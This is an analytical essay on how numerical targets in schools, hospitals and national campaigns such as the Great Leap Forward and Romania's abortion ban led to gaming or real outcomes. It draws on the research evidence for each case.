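South Carolina's school ratings, introduced in 2000, were harder to game in this way. Schools could exclude pupils from the exam only for disabilities or limited English, and only under federal guidelines. Besides exam results, the state counted how many pupils qualified for a merit scholarship and, from 2002–03, how many graduated. It also revised the formula repeatedly in the early years, which made it hard for schools to aim for a particular score.

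If the easiest-route explanation is right, struggling schools there should have improved with less harm to their weakest pupils. Eren, Figlio and colleagues (2023), in *School Accountability, Long-Run Criminal Activity, and Self-Sufficiency*, tested whether pressure on these schools affected their pupils as adults. On a scale from 1 to 5, a high school scoring just below 2.2 was rated "Unsatisfactory", the lowest rating, while one scoring 2.2 was rated "Below Average". Schools with either rating had to write improvement plans and could get expert help, but an Unsatisfactory school was at greater risk of losing its leaders or coming under state control. Comparing schools on either side of the line therefore mostly measures the effect of that threat.

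The journal version of the study, published in 2025, followed more than 54,000 pupils into their early thirties. *School accountability yields long-term gains for students* (Danelski, 2025) reports that pupils from schools just below the line were nearly 3 percentage points less likely to be arrested as adults, a fall of 12 percent. They were also less likely to go to prison, though that estimate is less precise. The study found no significant effect on their use of food aid or cash welfare.

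The welfare result had changed since the 2023 version, in which Eren and colleagues reported a fall of 2.8 points in welfare use and a smaller fall in arrests, of 1.8 points. Such a large change between versions is a reason for some caution, although arrests fell in both. The scores also take only a few values near the line, so the study depends on a fairly crude comparison. Choi objects that, in an earlier study of this kind, a ninth-grade rating doesn't capture the pressure pupils experience during their other three years of high school.

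The schools seem to have improved without spending much more money or replacing their teachers and principals. City Journal, the magazine of a free-market think tank, reports that more pupils passed the exit exam and that they rated their school's learning and social environment more highly. We can't tell from these changes exactly what the schools did. Among schools at the top of the rating scale, Eren and colleagues found no clear effect of a lower rating on pupils' later lives. That difference from the harm in Texas would be expected if stronger schools in South Carolina had fewer ways to hide weak pupils.

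Pressure may not be enough if teachers don't know how to improve. In *The long run effects of a teacher-focused school reform on student outcomes*, Cohodes, Eren and Ozturk (2026) compared two similar reforms and concluded that individual incentives for teachers were necessary but not sufficient. In Israel, the economist Victor Lavy found that pupils at very low-performing schools where teachers could earn bonuses went on to earn 8 to 9 percent more at ages 28 to 30, though chance could explain the difference.

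It also matters who is penalised. In Louisiana, eighth graders needed a minimum score in maths and English to move up to ninth grade. In *The Effect of Grade Retention on Adult Crime*, Eren, Lovenheim and Mocan compared pupils near the cut-off and found that repeating the year made them considerably more likely to have a criminal conviction by age 25. A child who must repeat a year loses friends and is older than their new classmates, while the threat of a state takeover falls mainly on adults who can change how the school works.

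### Comparing states with and without pressure

Every school in the Texas and South Carolina studies was part of a rating system, so comparing high-pressure with low-pressure schools cannot reveal harms or benefits that all of them shared. If every school cut music, for example, or testing made all pupils equally anxious, the comparison would not show the harm. Measuring these shared effects requires a comparison with pupils whose schools had no rating system.

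US states began attaching rewards and penalties to test scores at different times in the 1990s, often only in certain grades. Children who had just left those grades missed the pressure that slightly younger children in the same state faced. In *The Long-Run Effects of Consequential School Accountability*, Mansfield and Slichter (2026) compared how adult outcomes changed between these groups in states with and without the new systems.

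Mansfield and Slichter found that a typical system, with high-stakes tests in seven grades, increased schooling by 0.1 years, the equivalent of one pupil in ten staying for an extra year. Income rose too, but in most versions of the analysis the increase was statistically indistinguishable from zero. In their 2021 version, they estimated it at 0.2 to 0.5 percent for each year a pupil spent under pressure, of which the extra schooling would probably account for about 0.1 percentage points.

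These gains are small for such a prominent reform, though they could still be worth having. Mansfield and Slichter calculate that raising a pupil's income by 0.1 percent over a 40-year career at $60,000 a year would be worth about $1,000 today, or roughly $26,000 for a class of 25.

Mansfield and Slichter also looked for signs that schools had taught to the test and neglected everything else. If schools had done this on a large scale, their former pupils should have ended up in jobs that used more maths and writing and less science, creativity or knowledge of subjects such as art and history. They checked this with a government database of the skills each occupation requires and found almost no such shift. Each year of exposure changed the use of any skill by less than a hundredth of a standard deviation.

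That is good evidence against a large loss of skills that employers pay for. It is weaker evidence about the rest of education, because the measure assigns the same skills to everyone in an occupation. A nurse whose school dropped art and history may know less about both than an older colleague, but both nurses would get the same score. The main results are also limited to children who reached first grade by 1991, most of whom were too old to have spent long under No Child Left Behind.

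### Anxiety, risk-taking and exercise

Earnings and arrest records don't measure whether pupils were happy at school. *The Effects of No Child Left Behind on Children’s Socioemotional Outcomes* (Whitney and Candelaria, 2017) studies this using a national survey of children who started kindergarten in 1998. The children answered questions in the spring of third grade, just after the law passed, and again in fifth grade, once its penalties applied. Like Dee and Jacob's study of test scores, it compares states where the law brought new pressure with states that already had their own systems.

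Researchers examined ten outcomes, including anxiety about schoolwork, interest in school subjects and confidence in maths and reading, and found no consistent effect. According to a review by the Fordham Institute, an American education think tank, anxiety and interest in maths both rose modestly, but this could have been chance. With the usual 5 percent cut-off for each outcome, a policy that has no effect on ten unrelated outcomes still has a 40 percent chance of appearing to have a significant effect on at least one (1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40).

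Children from richer and poorer families may have reacted differently. Anxiety rose by 0.07 standard deviations in the richer half, while confidence and interest in maths rose by about 0.09 in the poorer half. These results come from even more comparisons, so they too could be due to chance. The survey also relied on young children's own answers and covered only the law's first two years, so it can't rule out harm that built up slowly or affected teenagers more.

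*Is Accountability Healthy for Students?* summarizes two studies that give more reason for concern. Holbein and Ladd (2015) found that pupils engaged in more "risky behaviors" when their schools were under more pressure, and Yin (2009) found that fewer teenage girls took physical education after states introduced accountability policies. A girl who gives up sport for extra maths may gain in one way and lose in another, but neither result shows how pupils' health or happiness changed in the long run.

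## Health targets aimed at one step of care

Hospitals can affect their patients' survival within days, much sooner than the ten years or so that schools take to affect their pupils' earnings. Even so, health services rarely make survival the target, because it depends so much on how ill patients were to begin with. One danger of targeting it is that surgeons may turn away sick patients, as some did in New York. Health services more often reward a step that should lead to survival, such as seeing emergency patients quickly, delivering babies in clinics or keeping discharged patients from coming back.

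### From a step in care to a life saved

Suppose a government pays women to give birth in clinics, and 10,000 women who would have given birth at home do so. Officials would record 10,000 more clinic births in each of the following cases, but the number of babies saved would differ. At home, 30 of every 1,000 newborns die. If the clinics prevent a third of those deaths, the payments save 100 babies. If only half the clinics are that good and the rest prevent no deaths, the payments save 50. If the babies of the women who respond to the payments also have half the usual risk of dying, the number falls to 25. And if the midwives in these clinics used to visit sick newborns in the villages, and 25 more of those newborns now die, the programme saves no lives overall.

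Spending on bad clinics and low-risk mothers only wastes money, but the midwives' absence causes deaths, the kind of loss the fragility of value argument predicts.

### England's four-hour limit

Since December 2004, hospitals in England have had to admit, transfer or discharge nearly all emergency patients within four hours of arrival. The requirement was 98 percent of patients at first and has been 95 percent since November 2010. Hospitals were under heavy pressure to meet it. In the early years the government rated hospitals from zero to three stars, and chief executives of hospitals with no stars could lose their jobs. By 2011–12, a hospital that missed the 95 percent level in any week was fined about $300 for each patient over the limit, while it received an average of $140 for treating an emergency patient.

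Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, called this way of running public services "targets with an element of terror" and compared it with Soviet planning. They described hospitals that kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until staff were confident of dealing with them in time. In a companion article, *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?*, they argued that a hospital's reported success could mean that care had improved everywhere, that it had improved only where it was measured, that the hospital had met the target in a way that defeated its purpose, or that it had manipulated the figures.

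Deaths are a good way to tell these apart, because hospitals can't easily misreport them. Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, linked death records to 24.7 million visits to 184 emergency departments between April 2011 and March 2013. They had no waiting times from before the target and no English hospitals without it, so they estimated its effect from the pattern of waits. A very large number of patients left just before the four-hour mark. The economists fitted a smooth curve to waits shorter than 180 minutes or longer than 400 minutes, and used it to estimate how long patients in between would have waited without the target. By this estimate, the target shortened waits in that range by 21 minutes on average, and by 59 minutes for patients it moved from above four hours to below.

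The effect on deaths was harder to estimate, because the limit changes which patients leave before the four-hour mark. Suppose 100 patients would leave in the hour before that mark without a limit, and 2 percent of them would die. Of the sicker patients who would stay longer, 5 percent would die. If the limit moves 25 of these patients into the earlier group, that group's death rate should rise to 2.6 percent even if nobody's care has changed. A rate of 2.3 percent would therefore mean the limit had saved lives, although it is higher than the original 2 percent.

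Gruber and colleagues made this comparison and found that the share of patients who died within 30 days was 0.4 percentage points lower than expected for the mix of patients, a fall of 14 percent. The share who died within a year was about 3 percent lower. The journal version, *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (2023), also reports the 21-minute reduction in waits and the 14 percent fall in deaths.

The time limit distorted doctors' decisions. They ordered slightly more tests, and a patient's chance of admission to a ward rose by 4.6 percentage points. The extra admissions brought no significant increase in procedures or days in hospital, so doctors seem to have made many of them to meet the time limit. They raised the government's costs by about 5 percent, or $43,000 for each year of life saved if the benefit lasted only a year, which is about the most that British health officials normally consider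 good value.

The extra admissions might also have saved lives, so the economists checked whether they or the shorter waits explained the fall in deaths. The target shortened waits most for patients with the most serious diagnoses. Deaths also fell most in this group, though its admissions rose no more than other patients' did. On days when wards were crowded, hospitals admitted fewer extra patients, but deaths fell by about the same amount. Both results suggest that the shorter waits, rather than the extra admissions, saved lives.

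The study's main weakness is its assumption that the patients doctors hurried were similar to those they left waiting. If doctors hurried healthier patients, the study exaggerates the benefit. The two groups were similar in age and in the share who came by ambulance. The hurried patients had slightly worse medical histories, which would make the true benefit larger than the study's estimate. But the records used to predict deaths explained only about 6 percent of the variation in who died, so a doctor at the bedside could have known much more. Gruber and colleagues reply that a department usually had only three or four patients approaching the limit at once, so doctors had little choice about whom to hurry.

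They also estimated that hospitals had recorded the wrong time for less than 1 percent of patients, so false entries can't explain the result. Patients held in ambulances are a bigger problem, because the clock started only when they entered the department. Anyone harmed while waiting at home for one of those ambulances would be missing from the study.

Still, this is good evidence that heavy pressure on a waiting time saved lives despite gaming. In *Have targets done more harm than good in the English NHS?* (2009), Gwyn Bevan himself answered no and argued that the targets had brought real improvements.

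### The limit in 2026

The four-hour limit still exists, but hospitals fall well short of it. The National Audit Office's *Managing the flow of patients through hospital from A&E* (2026) reports that the National Health Service (NHS) last met the 95 percent standard over a full year in 2013–14. The share of patients within the limit fell to 70.8 percent in 2022–23, then rose to 74.9 percent in 2025–26. NHS England's *Statistical commentary July 2026* (2026) gives 75.4 percent for July 2026. The NHS's interim goal is 85 percent by 2028–29.

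Even 74.9 percent overstates how well major emergency departments perform, because it includes minor injury units, which deal with about 97 percent of their patients in time. Major departments managed only 60.9 percent. If another million people went to minor injury units with sprains and cuts, the national figure would rise by about three-quarters of a point, but no seriously ill patient would be seen sooner.

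About 10 percent of patients now spend 12 hours or more in an emergency department, compared with around 3 percent before the pandemic. The Royal College of Emergency Medicine's *'Immediate' action needed on A&E crisis as 'brutal' winter on the horizon* (2026) puts the number at more than 170,000 people in October 2026 alone. A four-hour limit gives hospitals little reason to hurry these patients, since someone who has waited five hours counts as a failure however much longer they wait. In 2025 the NHS added a separate target that no more than 10 percent should wait 12 hours. It met that target in 2025–26, when such waits were still about three times as common as before the pandemic.

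These waits are probably dangerous. HealthExec's *Patients waiting 5-plus hours in the ED* describes a study of more than 5 million English patients, which found one extra death for every 82 people admitted six to eight hours after arrival. Sicker patients may wait longer for reasons the records don't capture, so this figure is weaker evidence of causation than the evidence from the four-hour spike.

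More pressure on emergency doctors might not help much. Between 2021 and 2025, the number of hospital doctors rose by 34 percent and the number of nurses by 23 percent, but waits improved little. The National Audit Office partly attributes this to full wards. On average, patients occupied 92 percent of hospital beds in 2025–26, and in April 2026 patients well enough to leave accounted for almost 15 percent of days spent in hospital.

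### India's payments for births in clinics

In 2005 India began paying women to give birth in a health facility. By 2014 the scheme, Janani Suraksha Yojana (JSY), had reached 54 million people, according to a study of maternal mortality in the state of Madhya Pradesh (Ng, Misra and colleagues, 2014, *An assessment of the impact of the JSY cash transfer program on...*). Payments were highest in states where few women used clinics. In rural parts of these states, a woman was entitled to 1,400 rupees for giving birth in a facility and 500 for giving birth at home. *Program evaluation of the Janani Suraksha Yojna* (Ved, Sundararaman and colleagues, 2012) found that officials often denied the payment for home births. The scheme also paid local health workers, who kept track of each pregnancy, according to *A decade of conditional cash transfer programs for reproductive health in India*.

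*The association between neonatal death and facility birth in regions of India* reports that the share of births in facilities rose from about 40 percent in 2005 to 80 percent in 2015, partly because of the scheme's payments. A review, *The effects of cash transfers and vouchers on the use and quality* of maternity care, found five evaluations that attributed an increase to the scheme and a sixth that found an increase in one state but not in another. Yet 30 of every 1,000 Indian newborns died in 2015.

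Two large studies have conflicting results on whether the payments saved babies' lives. Stephen Lim, who had earlier exposed the exaggerated vaccination figures, published the first with colleagues in 2010. They compared women who had received the money with similar women who hadn't, and found 2.3 fewer deaths in the first month of life per 1,000 live births among those who had. But a woman normally had to reach a clinic to be paid, and women who manage that may live nearer a good road or have more helpful families. Their babies might have done better even without the payments.

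Timothy Powell-Jackson and colleagues partly avoided this problem in 2015 by comparing districts where the scheme had spread at different speeds. They also found that more women used maternity services, especially poorer and less educated women, but they found no strong evidence that fewer newborns died. Some women had merely switched from private clinics to public ones. The scheme was meant to make childbirth safer, but it was also associated with more pregnancies, each of which carries some risk.

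Powell-Jackson's comparison is fairer, but it could easily miss a modest benefit. If 30 percent of mothers in a district received the money and Lim's estimate was right, deaths across the district would fall by only about 0.7 per 1,000 births. The evidence is consistent with either a small benefit or none.

Results for mothers are similar. Ng and colleagues followed districts in Madhya Pradesh, where the share of births supported by the scheme rose from 14 to 80 percent between 2005 and 2010. Maternal deaths fell, but no faster in districts where the scheme had grown more. In *India’s Conditional Cash Transfer Programme (the JSY) to Promote Institutional Birth*, Randive, Diwan and De Costa (2013) also found no significant link between clinic births and maternal deaths across nine poorer states.

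Poor care in the clinics is the obvious explanation. It is less likely that the payments mainly drew in low-risk mothers, because they had most effect on poorer women, whose babies are usually in more danger. In 2017 Katherine Semrau and colleagues published a trial that tried to improve care in 120 facilities in Uttar Pradesh. In half of them, coaches helped staff follow a checklist of basic practices, such as washing their hands and checking the mother's blood pressure. After two months, staff with coaches carried out 73 percent of these practices, compared with 42 percent for staff without them, but deaths didn't fall. Perhaps the checklist couldn't make up for a lack of equipment and specialists when a birth went badly wrong.

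In the Kenyan cash trial, infant deaths fell even in places far from any hospital, so a payment tied to clinic births might not have produced the full benefit.

### American penalties for readmissions

A patient who returns to hospital soon after going home may have left too early or without enough help. In 2010 Congress therefore voted to penalise hospitals where too many Medicare patients came back within 30 days. The penalties began in October 2012, first covering patients treated for heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia, and the maximum later rose to 3 percent of a hospital's Medicare payments for inpatient care.

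Recorded readmission rates soon improved. *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality During and After Hospitalization* (2018) found that the pneumonia readmission rate was flat before the law, then fell by 0.052 percentage points a month, or about 0.6 a year, between the law's announcement and the first penalties.

Some of this improvement came from a change in paperwork. Medicare adjusts readmission rates for how ill patients are, judging partly by the diagnoses on the hospital's bill. Around the time of the law, new billing standards let hospitals list more diagnoses. Patients then looked sicker on paper, so the same number of readmissions gave a lower adjusted rate, which could have happened even if no hospital had tried to cheat. In 2019 Christopher Ody and colleagues calculated that allowing for this change cut the apparent improvement by 48 percent. When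 they also allowed for the targeted groups' higher starting rates, the remaining improvement was statistically indistinguishable from the improvement in groups the penalties didn't cover.

The economist Atul Gupta found a larger response to the programme in 2021. He compared hospitals that faced stronger and weaker incentives under the penalty formula, and attributed about two-thirds of the fall in readmissions to the penalties. He estimated that about half of the fall came from better care and the rest from hospitals admitting returning patients more selectively. A hospital can treat a returning patient in its emergency department, or keep them for observation, without recording a readmission. Rishi Wadhera and colleagues found in 2019 that such visits had increased enough that patients were returning more often overall.

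A more serious worry is that some of these patients needed to be admitted. In 2018 Wadhera and colleagues examined about 8 million hospital stays from 2005 to 2015, divided into four periods of two and a half years. Among heart failure patients, the share who died within 30 days of leaving hospital was already rising, by 0.27 percentage points between the first two periods. It then rose by 0.49 points after the law's announcement and by 0.52 after the penalties began. Deaths after pneumonia also increased, but deaths after heart attacks didn't. The increase was mainly among patients who had not been readmitted, as one would expect if hospitals were turning away people in danger.

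However, Wadhera and colleagues found no significant rise in deaths when they counted from the day of admission instead of the day of discharge. Hospitals may have sent dying patients home sooner, which would raise the death rate after discharge without any extra deaths. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients die within 45 days of admission. If 60 die in hospital and 40 afterwards, the death rate after discharge is 40 out of 940, or 4.3 percent. If ten of the patients who would have died in hospital go home to die instead, the rate rises to 50 out of 950, or 5.3 percent.

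Other studies found less sign of harm. In the 2018 study of pneumonia readmissions, deaths after discharge were rising by 0.005 points a month before the law, and that trend did not change significantly afterwards, while deaths in hospital kept falling. Kumar Dharmarajan and colleagues reported in 2017 that hospitals with larger falls in readmissions tended, if anything, to have slightly larger falls in deaths after discharge.

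*Thirty-Day Postdischarge Mortality Among Black and White Patients 65 Years and Older* reports more mixed results. Among white patients, the death rate for heart failure was 0.67 points higher than earlier trends predicted, while the rate for pneumonia was close to the prediction. Heart failure readmissions fell more among black patients, but their death rate was not significantly above the prediction. If refused admissions were causing the deaths, we would expect a larger excess among black patients, although the estimates for them are imprecise.

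The penalties may have harmed some people with heart failure, but the evidence that they caused many extra deaths is weak. A 2023 Australian study, *Unplanned 30-day readmissions, comorbidity and impact on one-year mortality following incident heart failure hospitalisation*, still described the question as debated.

### Britain's payments to family doctors

Since 2004 British family doctors have earned money for meeting a long list of targets, such as checking the blood pressure of patients with diabetes. At first the payments could make up about a quarter of a practice's income. Because they covered only some kinds of care, they are a good test of the multitask model's prediction that people will neglect unrewarded work.

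A 2011 study by Tim Doran and colleagues used records from 148 English practices to compare 23 kinds of care that earned practices money with 19 that didn't. In the first year, improvement sped up for 22 of the 23 rewarded kinds. It then levelled off, and by 2006–07 only 14 were still ahead of their earlier trends. The unrewarded kinds stayed on their earlier trend in the first year but had fallen significantly below it by 2006–07.

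This looks like real divergence on a small scale. But the estimate depends on the assumption that unrewarded care would have kept improving at the same rate for three more years, and care can still improve while falling below that trend.

Some of the gain in rewarded care may have been better record-keeping. When the NHS stopped paying for 12 indicators in 2014, Mark Minchin and colleagues found that records of lifestyle advice to patients with high blood pressure fell by 62 percentage points. Thyroid tests, which laboratories record automatically, fell by only 12 points. Doctors probably gave less advice, but they also had less reason to record it.

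The payments had no clear effect on survival. In 2016 Andrew Ryan and colleagues compared Britain with a weighted mix of other rich countries and estimated 3.7 fewer deaths a year per 100,000 people from the illnesses the scheme covered, with an uncertainty range from 8.2 fewer to 0.8 more. One reason may be that many patients were already getting the care it paid for. Brian Serumaga and colleagues found in 2011 that treatment of high blood pressure was already good and improving before the payments began, and that the payments had no detectable effect on treatment or on patients' rates of stroke and heart attack.

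### Why one target saved lives

The four-hour limit targeted long waits, which can themselves kill patients. Gruber and colleagues found that most of the prevented deaths were among patients with conditions known to benefit from fast treatment, and the longest waits had been among the sickest. By contrast, moving a birth from home to a clinic helps only if the clinic can handle an emergency, and another blood pressure check does little for a patient whose doctor was already treating them properly.

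The effect of each target also depended on the easiest way to meet it, as it did in Texas schools. Gaming does less damage when the shortcut still gives patients most of what they need. An English doctor short of time could admit a patient to a ward, which cost money but still ended the wait. An American hospital could keep a returning patient under observation, which lowered its readmission rate whether or not the patient was any better.

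That may be less true in England now. Gruber and colleagues studied years when hospitals were close to the 95 percent level and could usually find a bed. Wards are now so full that a patient may spend the night in a corridor after a doctor orders an admission.

The contrast between the four programmes is probably smaller than it looks, because the studies measured deaths in different populations. Gruber and colleagues looked only at patients whose waits the target had affected. Powell-Jackson and Ryan looked at whole districts and a whole country, where most people got the same care as before. A 14 percent fall in deaths among a small group of patients could easily go undetected in figures like those.

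Health services could also design targets that are harder to meet in ways that harm patients. A patient who dies can't be readmitted, so a death doesn't worsen the score of a hospital judged only on readmissions. *Impact on hospital ranking of basing readmission measures on a composite endpoint* tested a measure that counts both readmissions within seven days and deaths in hospital, using 344,565 admissions to 204 hospitals. The variance between hospitals was about four times as large on the combined measure as on readmissions alone. To capture the deaths that worried Wadhera and colleagues, the measure would also have to count patients who die after going home.

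## National campaigns that put one number above all else

Some governments have used police, prison and hunger to push a single number, and have punished people who warned that the push was going wrong. This was much harsher pressure than in England, where the chief executive of a hospital that missed the four-hour limit might lose their job. In 1958 China set out to multiply its steel and grain output, in 1966 Romania banned abortion to raise the number of births, and from 1980 China limited most couples to one child.

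### China's Great Leap Forward

In late 1957 Mao Zedong, China's leader, declared that the country would overtake Britain in fifteen years. Through his campaign, the Great Leap Forward, he aimed to double steel output in a single year, and he assumed that huge collective farms would produce far more grain. The government merged farms into some 26,500 communes, banned private grain sales and moved villagers into industry. An, Li and Yang (2001) report in *China's Great Leap* that the number of farm workers fell by 38 million between 1957 and 1958. Villagers also made iron in small furnaces of mud and brick, and the government counted it toward output even though it was of poor quality.

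China's recorded steel output more than tripled between 1957 and 1960, then fell almost to its old level in 1961. Grain output fell by 15 percent in 1959 and by another 16 percent in 1960. The famine that followed killed between 16.5 and 45 million people, according to estimates in Meng, Qian and Yared (2015), *The Institutional Causes of China’s Great Famine, 1959-1961*.

The range is wide partly because researchers disagree about how many people would have died anyway. In a population of 650 million, assuming a normal death rate of 15 per 1,000 a year instead of 10 lowers the estimate of famine deaths over four years by 13 million. Ó Gráda (2011) argues in *Great Leap into Famine* that the highest estimate assumes an implausibly low normal death rate, and puts the range among specialist demographers at 18 to 32.5 million.

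Chinese officials competed to report implausibly large harvests. The highest claimed rice yield rose from about 24 tonnes per hectare on 12 July 1958 to about 450 on 5 September, according to figures in a preliminary draft of *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016). Chinese farmers today harvest about 7 tonnes per hectare. All 22 provinces in the draft's data exaggerated their 1958 grain output, Jilin by 13 percent and Shandong by 308 percent. The government reported a national harvest of 375 million tonnes, but the actual harvest was about 200 million.

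China's leaders therefore worried about where to store all the grain. Farmers sowed 13 percent less land with grain in 1959 than in 1957, while the state took 64 million tonnes from them, up from 46 million. Net exports reached a record 4.2 million tonnes that year, enough to feed about 20 million people for a year at 200 kilograms each.

Meng and colleagues argue that villages still kept enough food on average to prevent mass starvation, so its distribution must have been very unequal. They also found that in the famine years, but not in other years, more people died in regions that grew more grain per head. They attribute this to the government setting each region's levy in advance, based on past harvests, and taking a larger share from productive regions. The table gives an invented example, in kilograms of grain per person, of two regions whose harvests both fall by a fifth.

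| | Grain-rich region | Grain-poor region |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harvest | 400 | 250 |
| Levy set in advance | 180 | 30 |
| Left if the forecast is right | 220 | 220 |
| Actual harvest | 320 | 200 |
| Left after the levy | 140 | 170 |

Meng and colleagues estimate that this mechanism explains 32 to 43 percent of the deaths. Their calculation that villagers had an average of about 2,300 calories a day after the 1959 levy is less secure. Ó Gráda warns that the margin for error was much narrower if the output figures were still inflated or included the husks.

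Bad weather also reduced the harvests. In *The Great Leap Forward*, Li and Yang attribute 61 percent of the fall in grain output to government policy, chiefly the decisions to move workers and land out of farming and to take too much of the crop.

Taking too much grain also reduced the next harvest. An and colleagues describe this with a simple equation:

hₜ = δhₜ₋₁ + cₜ

Here h is a farm worker's physical strength in year t, c is the food they eat that year, and δ is the share of last year's strength that carries over. The food comes from the previous harvest, after the state has taken its levy. In the paper's simulation, a government expects collective farming to raise productivity by 40 percent, but productivity falls by 5 percent. The government moves workers to industry and raises the levy. A year later it learns that productivity has fallen and sends workers back, but output still drops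 to its lowest point because the farmers are weak from hunger. If the government takes another year to change course, the collapse is deeper and lasts longer.

This helps explain why a hard push can do much more damage than a mild one. A state that takes a little grain draws on stores that villagers might never need. Once those are gone, every further tonne comes out of meals or next year's seed. Chinese farmers in 1959 had no spare grain left, whereas Indian teachers offered a bonus could respond by using spare time.

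### Why relief took so long

The first signs of famine appeared in 1958, but Beijing did not begin systematic relief until 1961. Fan and colleagues estimate that 4 million people died of the famine in 1959 and 10 million in 1960.

Reporting bad news was dangerous. At a party meeting at Lushan in July 1959, the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the Great Leap Forward and its false harvest reports. Mao removed him, and the government, which had begun to moderate the campaign, intensified it again. The head of the national statistics bureau advised his provincial directors to report whatever their leaders wanted and to keep the real figures in case anyone asked for them later.

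The government had also got rid of its other sources of information. Without private markets, rising grain prices could not reveal a shortage, and the state-run newspapers printed only successes. Late in 1960, after news of mass deaths in Xinyang, Henan province, Mao asked his bodyguards to visit their home villages and tell him what they saw.

Fan and colleagues studied grain movements for evidence of what provincial and central officials knew about the famine. Provincial officials could return some of the grain to hungry villages without telling Beijing, and by 1959 they were returning more of it where the famine was worse. The central government decided how much grain left each province, and it didn't start favouring the worst-hit provinces until 1961. This suggests that provincial officials knew about the famine but Beijing didn't grasp its extent.

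They therefore doubt Meng and colleagues' argument that the levy was inflexible by nature. After floods in 1954, the state took less grain from Hubei province and sent it extra grain. The state normally lowered levies where harvests were bad, but it didn't in 1959 and 1960. The two explanations are fairly compatible, since a levy based on a forecast does the most harm when nobody dares to correct the forecast.

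But some officials did report shortages to Beijing in 1959, and it told them to find their own solutions. Ó Gráda accuses Mao of "reckless miscalculation and culpable ignorance" rather than deliberate starvation.

Ambition may have mattered as well as fear. Kung and Chen (2011), in *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, argued that provincial leaders took too much grain to improve their chances of promotion. However, the editors of the American Political Science Review, which published the paper, warned in 2023 under the same title that possible errors make its core findings unreliable and that the original data are unavailable. Kung (2014), in *The Emperor Strikes Back*, compared leaders just above and just below the line for full membership of the party's Central Committee and again found that rank affected how much grain they took. The idea is plausible, but the 2011 estimates deserve little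 weight.

Once the government acted, it did so on a large scale, sending workers back to the land, cutting the levy and importing 5.8 million tonnes of grain in 1961. Deaths fell to about 2 million that year, even though villages kept less grain per person than in 1960. They may have fallen partly because the weakest people had already died. The harvest didn't pass its 1957 level until 1966.

### Romania's ban on abortion

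Romania's birth figures, unlike China's harvest figures, were real. In 1965 the country had about four abortions for every live birth, because abortion was legal and modern contraceptives were scarce. In October 1966 its communist leader, Nicolae Ceaușescu, abruptly banned abortion, except for older women, mothers of several children, and cases of rape or medical danger. He also stopped imports of contraceptives. *Abortion Ban and the Next Generation's Family Formation Decisions* (Köksal, Balbo and Billari, 2026) describes compulsory gynaecological examinations, extra taxes on childless couples and prison for doctors who performed illegal abortions. The rewards for having children were small, with a grant of about one month's wage for a new baby.

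Births in Romania rose from 273,687 in 1966 to 527,764 in 1967, according to Country Studies' *Demographic Policy*. The total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have over her lifetime at that year's birth rates, nearly doubled from 1.9 to 3.6. It then fell to 2.9 by 1970 and 2.2 in the early 1980s, as Horga, Gerdts and Potts show in *The remarkable story of Romanian women's struggle to manage their fertility*. Women had found illegal abortions and smuggled contraceptives. The government responded by tightening the rules again in the mid-1980s.

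A sudden rise in the total fertility rate can greatly exaggerate the change in family size. If a woman who wants two children has her second in 1967 instead of 1970, the rate rises in 1967 and falls in 1970, but she still has two children. Economists therefore also count how many children women have had by the end of their childbearing years.

Economists disagree about how much Romania's ban raised fertility. Pop-Eleches (2009), in *The Supply of Birth Control Methods, Education and Fertility*, compared Romanian women with women in Hungary and found that those who spent most of their fertile years under the ban had about 0.5 more children each, a 25 percent increase. He considers this an upper bound on how much restricting birth control can raise fertility. In a survey article quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Can government coerce women into having more babies?* (2026), Michael Geruso and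 Dean Spears compared Romania with Bulgaria and found no sizable lasting gain.

Each comparison depends on how well one neighbouring country shows what would have happened in Romania without the ban. The fall in births after the ban ended, about 30 percent, is more informative. Pop-Eleches used neighbouring Moldova, where abortion had stayed legal, to allow for the effects of the collapse of communism. So even in its last years, the ban was still making women have children they would otherwise have avoided. The total fertility rate dropped from 3.2 to 2.1 among women with only primary education, and from 1.4 to 1.0 among university graduates.

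Many women died as a result of the ban. Maternal deaths rose from 85 per 100,000 live births in 1965 to 169 in 1989. Unsafe abortions caused 147 of those 169, or roughly 540 deaths that year, given about 370,000 births. Deaths from all other complications of pregnancy and birth kept falling, so a general decline in medical care can't explain the increase. Ceaușescu fell in December 1989, and the new government lifted the ban within days. Horga and colleagues report that the maternal death rate had halved a year later.

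*The Impact of an Abortion Ban on Socioeconomic Outcomes of Children* (Pop-Eleches, 2006) found that children born after the ban did worse than children from similar families born before it. On average, however, children born after the ban stayed in school longer and had better jobs, because educated city women had used abortion most and so the ban raised their births most.

Average schooling can rise even when crowded classrooms reduce every child's schooling. In an invented example, 20 children have educated parents and average 12 years of schooling before a ban, while 80 others average 9 years, so the overall average is 9.6. After the ban, there are 60 children with educated parents and 120 others, and crowding reduces every child's schooling by 0.2 years. The overall average still rises to 9.8, because the share of children with educated parents has grown from a fifth to a third.

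Averages don't show how badly some children fared. Köksal and colleagues cite unofficial estimates that parents abandoned 150,000 to 200,000 children or placed them in institutions, where conditions were often terrible.

This is a clear case of real divergence. The ban produced real extra births, at least at first, by taking away women's control over pregnancy and much of their safety. It lasted 23 years and ended only because the government fell.

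### China's one-child policy

In 1980 China's government began limiting most couples to one child because it expected slower population growth to make the country richer. Couples who broke the rules could face heavy fines or lose their jobs, and local officials forced many women to have abortions or sterilisations. Doctors performed about 20 million sterilisations in 1983. From 1984 the government relaxed the rules in much of the countryside, letting many couples there have a second child if the first was a girl.

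China's fertility rate fell from nearly six children per woman in 1970 to below three in 1979, during a campaign for later marriage, longer gaps between children and smaller families. Officials have credited birth control policy with preventing 400 million births. In 2015 the sociologist Martin Whyte and the demographers Wang Feng and Cai Yong argued that most of the decline came before the one-child policy, and that economic growth would have kept fertility falling anyway, as it did in other Asian countries.

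The demographer Daniel Goodkind disagreed in 2017. He used fertility trends in other countries to estimate how China's population would have grown without any birth restrictions since 1971, and concluded that the restrictions had made it 360 to 520 million smaller by 2015. That figure includes the descendants that people who were never born would have had, and it covers the 1970s campaign, which was also often coercive. Both sides accept that fertility fell greatly, but they disagree about how much it would have fallen without coercion.

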